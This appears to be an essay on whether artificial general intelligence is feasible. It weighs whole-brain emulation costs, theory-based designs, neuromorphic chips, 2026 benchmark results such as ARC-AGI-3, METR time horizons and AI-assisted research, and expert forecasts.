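Work on the fly shows how much brain activity a model can reproduce from wiring. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the map of a female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) explains that the map supplied only the pattern of connections and the number of contacts. Another model predicted whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and every neuron got the same firing threshold. When the researchers stimulated the simulated sugar sensors, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it does in a living fly. They tested further predictions on living flies, and some were correct but others were not.

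In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model came from the 2024 work and that Eon had not released the new part, which links the model to the body. Without that part, outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from the wiring and how much from the engineering around it. Eon plans a mouse brain within two years, which looks very optimistic given that only 0.2 percent of a mouse brain has been mapped in detail.

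### What a human emulation would cost

Brain mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 for recent zebrafish work. For the mouse, a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that correcting errors alone would cost $7 to 21 billion. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Maximilian Schons for Asimov Press, now estimates that the whole mouse map would take about $100 million and five years. The savings come from swelling the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, from protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and from better AI tracing.

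That would be $1.40 per neuron, or $120 billion for a human brain. Scaling by volume instead gives $300 billion, since a human brain is about 3,000 times the size of a mouse's, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*. A large country could afford either sum, if the mouse estimate is right and the cost per neuron or per unit of volume doesn't rise with brain size.

Equipment is a problem of similar scale. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that one microscope using the best current method would need 900,000 years to image a human brain. Faster optics could cut this to 16,000 years, or to ten years with 1,600 microscopes, but these instruments do not yet resolve enough detail. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than two billion one-terabyte discs. The best compression reported so far, up to 128-fold, could reduce that to about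 20 million discs.

The scarcest resource for brain emulation is data on how living neurons behave. Researchers can image a preserved brain over many years, but they must record neural activity while the animal is alive, and even in mice they can record only about 1 percent of neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then apply those rules to larger brains. Emulation would fail if the rules didn't carry over, or if preserving the brain destroyed essential details.

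Schons expects a human brain emulation within the next few decades. Fewer than 500 people work directly on this, so slow progress so far is only weak evidence that it is impossible. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. That affects how useful they would be, but an emulation that thought as well as the original person would still be an AGI, even if it were expensive.

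### Design from theory, or on other hardware

There is much less evidence that a mind can be designed from theory. Lenat's Cyc project collected millions of hand-written facts and rules over more than three decades without approaching general intelligence. Around 2000 Marcus Hutter developed a mathematical theory of an ideal agent, AIXI, which considers every program that could be generating its experiences, favours the shorter ones and picks the action with the best expected result. No computer can run it. A version restricted to programs of at most L bits, each running for at most t steps, needs about t × 2^L steps for every decision. Even when L is 100 bits, that is about 10^30 times t, and a genome has billions of bits. Simplified versions have learned small games such as a reduced Pac-Man.

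Other hardware has produced more solid results, mainly in energy use. IBM's NorthPole chip, described in 2023, keeps its memory next to its processing units and classified about 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with comparable technology. This partly answers Dettmers, although the whole network has to fit in the chip's own memory. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, simulates 1.15 billion simple neurons using at most 2.6 kilowatts. Seventy-five of these machines would have as many neurons as the brain and roughly a tenth as many synapses, and would use about 200 kilowatts. They would still need a design for how those neurons connect and learn.

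Understanding is the scarcest resource here, and it can be bought less reliably than chips or microscopes. A theorist who found the right principles might need very little computation. The route would fail if intelligence consists of many separate tricks that only evolution or training can assemble, with no compact theory that people can grasp.

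## What present AI systems show about feasibility

After the Wright brothers flew, nobody needed to cite birds as evidence that flying machines were feasible. AI systems can likewise make the argument from evolution unnecessary, because anyone can test them directly.

A single system could show that AGI is feasible, but it would have to do a representative sample of people's cognitive work as well as competent people do, including tasks new to it, at a running cost people could afford. Someone other than the system's maker would have to choose the tasks. If a system failed, that would show only that its design fell short at that size.

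Partial successes are evidence too, but how much they show depends on which possible obstacle we are considering. Machines that could never acquire good judgement about open-ended problems might still get perfect scores on puzzles with definite answers, so those scores would not help us decide whether this obstacle exists. The same scores could rule out a different obstacle, such as an inability to cope with anything unfamiliar.

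### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The games require only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The score also depends on how many actions the player uses, so a system can't do well by trying everything.

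When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent for two other leading models. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a different set-up, it scored 99.9 percent.

The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long conversations. News reports often compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that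 the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same mistake.

Letting a model keep its reasoning seems reasonable, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but the harness makes a very large difference to scores. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 percent on the Standard harness and 96.7 percent with the adapter. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the earlier low scores therefore probably reflected poor memory more than an inability to learn the games. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. A model that did so would answer the objection that success depends on the harness.

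Astra also learned the games from little experience. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few actions. The comparison does not account for what Astra had already learned in training.

Astra's best run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 attempts. It also calculates that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra is extremely expensive compared with a brain, but its costs are well within what people could afford.

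### Hard problems with checkable answers

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote to have definite answers a program can check. The outlet QbitAI put the best score at about 5 percent when the tier appeared in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, found errors in many of the original problems and released a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, but the corrections alone can't explain an improvement this large.

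This result is strong evidence that present methods can produce long and difficult reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of a mathematician's job, which includes deciding which problems are worth solving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning drives much of the progress.

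### How long a task can be

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tests them on tasks closer to ordinary work, mostly in software. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80 percent horizon is much shorter.

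METR measured a 50 percent horizon of under 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. It considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. Adding more of these tasks is slow and expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. If horizons double every four months, doubling the length of the tasks a suite covers would keep it useful for only four more months.

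METR published a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

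Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are direct evidence about obstacles that puzzle scores could not reveal, but they come from a few tasks and describe the models of one year.

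### AI doing AI research

Internal figures from AI companies show how models perform on work not designed as a test. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own. The last two columns of the table extrapolate roughly from these figures, assuming that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length, and that 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical of the two ranges.

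| Month (2026) | Success, 2–4 hour tasks | Success, 4–8 hour tasks | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 50 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the length of task that agents complete half the time grew more than two and a half times in seven months, while the length they complete 80 percent of the time grew by less than a third. The 80 percent figures are less certain because they lie far below the range of the data, but the investor and author Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which puts the 80 percent horizon on real work at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools at OpenAI.

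Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times too high for OpenAI's own tasks. Up to a factor of ten could arise because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the same field might be much faster. The rest is harder to attribute to METR's measurement method. A benchmark needs clear instructions and a clear criterion of success, but real work often lacks both.

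Agents' success at OpenAI also varies greatly with the kind of work. They completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's pre-training specialists said they had developed some ideas together with an agent, but its post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind its latest models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, so the trend doesn't measure ability alone.

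Running costs, at least, do not look prohibitive. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, and agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. If both figures describe the same researchers, an agent costs about $53 an hour. That is comparable to a professional's wage, although an hour of an agent's work is not necessarily worth the same as an hour of a person's.

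In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its general index of capabilities. Epoch is one small workplace, but doing its work is much closer to what most definitions of AGI require than solving a puzzle or a mathematics problem is.

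Anthropic's evidence is more dramatic and harder to check. In September 2026 the company said that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. It used its own models to make the ratings. METR then examined internal data and interviewed staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the factor could be nearer 1.3 or 3. It also concluded that the company's use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

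Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. The conclusion also concerns well-specified tasks, on which models were already strong. If AI is speeding up research, engineers may overcome more obstacles in a given number of years, but we can't infer that faster research would overcome the rest.

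### Has AGI arrived?

Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI presented Astra as the likely beginning of AGI, and that Brockman closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A high score on small games does not show that a system meets this definition. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work.

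ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said before Astra that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No single test could establish that. In 2024 Chollet proposed a more practical standard, that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. A machine could meet this demanding standard, so new results could change ARC Prize's decision not to call Astra AGI.

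### Which objections could a result refute?

The objection that models are unreliable on long tasks is the easiest to test and the one that present evidence supports best. It would no longer hold if a model's 80 percent horizon, the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, rose from minutes to weeks on ordinary, unselected work.

In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of neural networks, disputed that Astra is AGI, according to the newspaper Expansión. He has argued for many years that such networks fail on cases unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. His position can be tested, because in 2022 he listed five things an AI system would have to do before he would call it AGI, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. The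 kitchen test would not count under a definition of AGI that covers only cognitive tasks.

Astra's success with unfamiliar games counts against the strongest form of Marcus's view. But ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's rules in a compact algebraic shorthand. In one test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver, then added separate programs for combat and moving guards. Marcus could fairly say that this is the symbolic reasoning he has been recommending. He would then be right about what intelligence needs, though mistaken if he thought that networks could not learn to reason symbolically.

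Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his older arguments concerns errors. If a model has a probability e of going irretrievably wrong at each token, its chance of completing n tokens correctly is

(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, the formula gives a 37 percent chance for 1,000 tokens but only about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000. Models now complete some tasks that require far more than 10,000 tokens, which would be nearly impossible if the formula held. The formula assumes that a model never notices and corrects its mistakes. In the maze game, one of Astra's programs compared its predictions with what actually happened, so that it could notice and correct mistakes.

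LeCun's other main argument is that text contains too little information about the physical world. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He wants machines to learn predictive models of the world from video and similar data. A language model that did everything people do at a desk would refute his claim about cognitive work, although he could reply that a system with reinforcement learning, images and tools was no longer just a language model. LeCun does not think that AGI is infeasible, because he expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by a different route.

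Van Rooij's objection does concern feasibility, but it is the hardest to test. No experiment could refute the Ingenia theorem, because it is mathematics, and van Rooij and colleagues can dismiss any human-like machine as a decoy. But her forecast that technology companies won't get close to human-level cognition would be testable if she said in advance what would count as close.

### Forecasts that allow for "not this century"

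The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey on both whether AGI will arrive before 2100 and when it will arrive. Many forecasts cover only the timing. In April and May 2026 the institute questioned a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

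The institute asked for the probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80 percent. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. AGI would then become more likely than not in the late 2050s, several years after the conditional median of 2050.

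The remaining 20 percent includes the chance that AGI is infeasible, but also the chance that wars, bans or a loss of interest prevent it. It covers cases where a machine does all the required work but costs six times as much as people, where a government keeps the machine for itself, or where most of the panel refuses to call it AGI. Someone who holds the median view should therefore put the chance that AGI is infeasible in practice below 20 percent, unless they think the panel could wrongly agree that AGI exists. Because 80 percent is the median of the experts' estimates, the remainder is not the share of experts who expect AGI never to arrive.

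Questions about what a panel will later decide are easy to misread. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for correcting its framing of an earlier such question.

In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for "full automation of labor" is 2116. In a survey one year earlier, it was 2164. Both dates fall after this century, but forecasts that shift by 48 years in one year are weak evidence about what is feasible.

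The 2026 panel's forecasts may already be out of date. Its experts expected the best 80 percent horizon on METR's benchmark to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed, and Astra came out four months later. But even if the panel was too cautious about benchmarks, it may not have been too cautious about AGI, which also requires judgement that benchmarks mostly don't test.

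### What learning from human data leaves open

Astra and its rivals first learned from text, code and images that people had made. Their success is evidence that engineers can build very capable systems on top of what human minds have produced, on a budget a large company can afford. The same success is not evidence that digital evolution could produce such minds from scratch. A language model trained on human writing could do equally well whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in a billion, because the writing exists in both cases.

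Some recent work relies less on human data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that networks with only 7 million weights and no pretraining performed competitively on earlier ARC puzzles. It also describes evolutionary methods that use feedback to improve a program over many rounds. These results suggest that a system can learn some kinds of abstract reasoning without training on internet text. But people designed the puzzles and supplied the feedback used to measure each method's progress. Results from language models can't substitute for a test of blind digital evolution, in which researchers would start with simple replicators, supply no human examples and see whether general problem-solving appeared.
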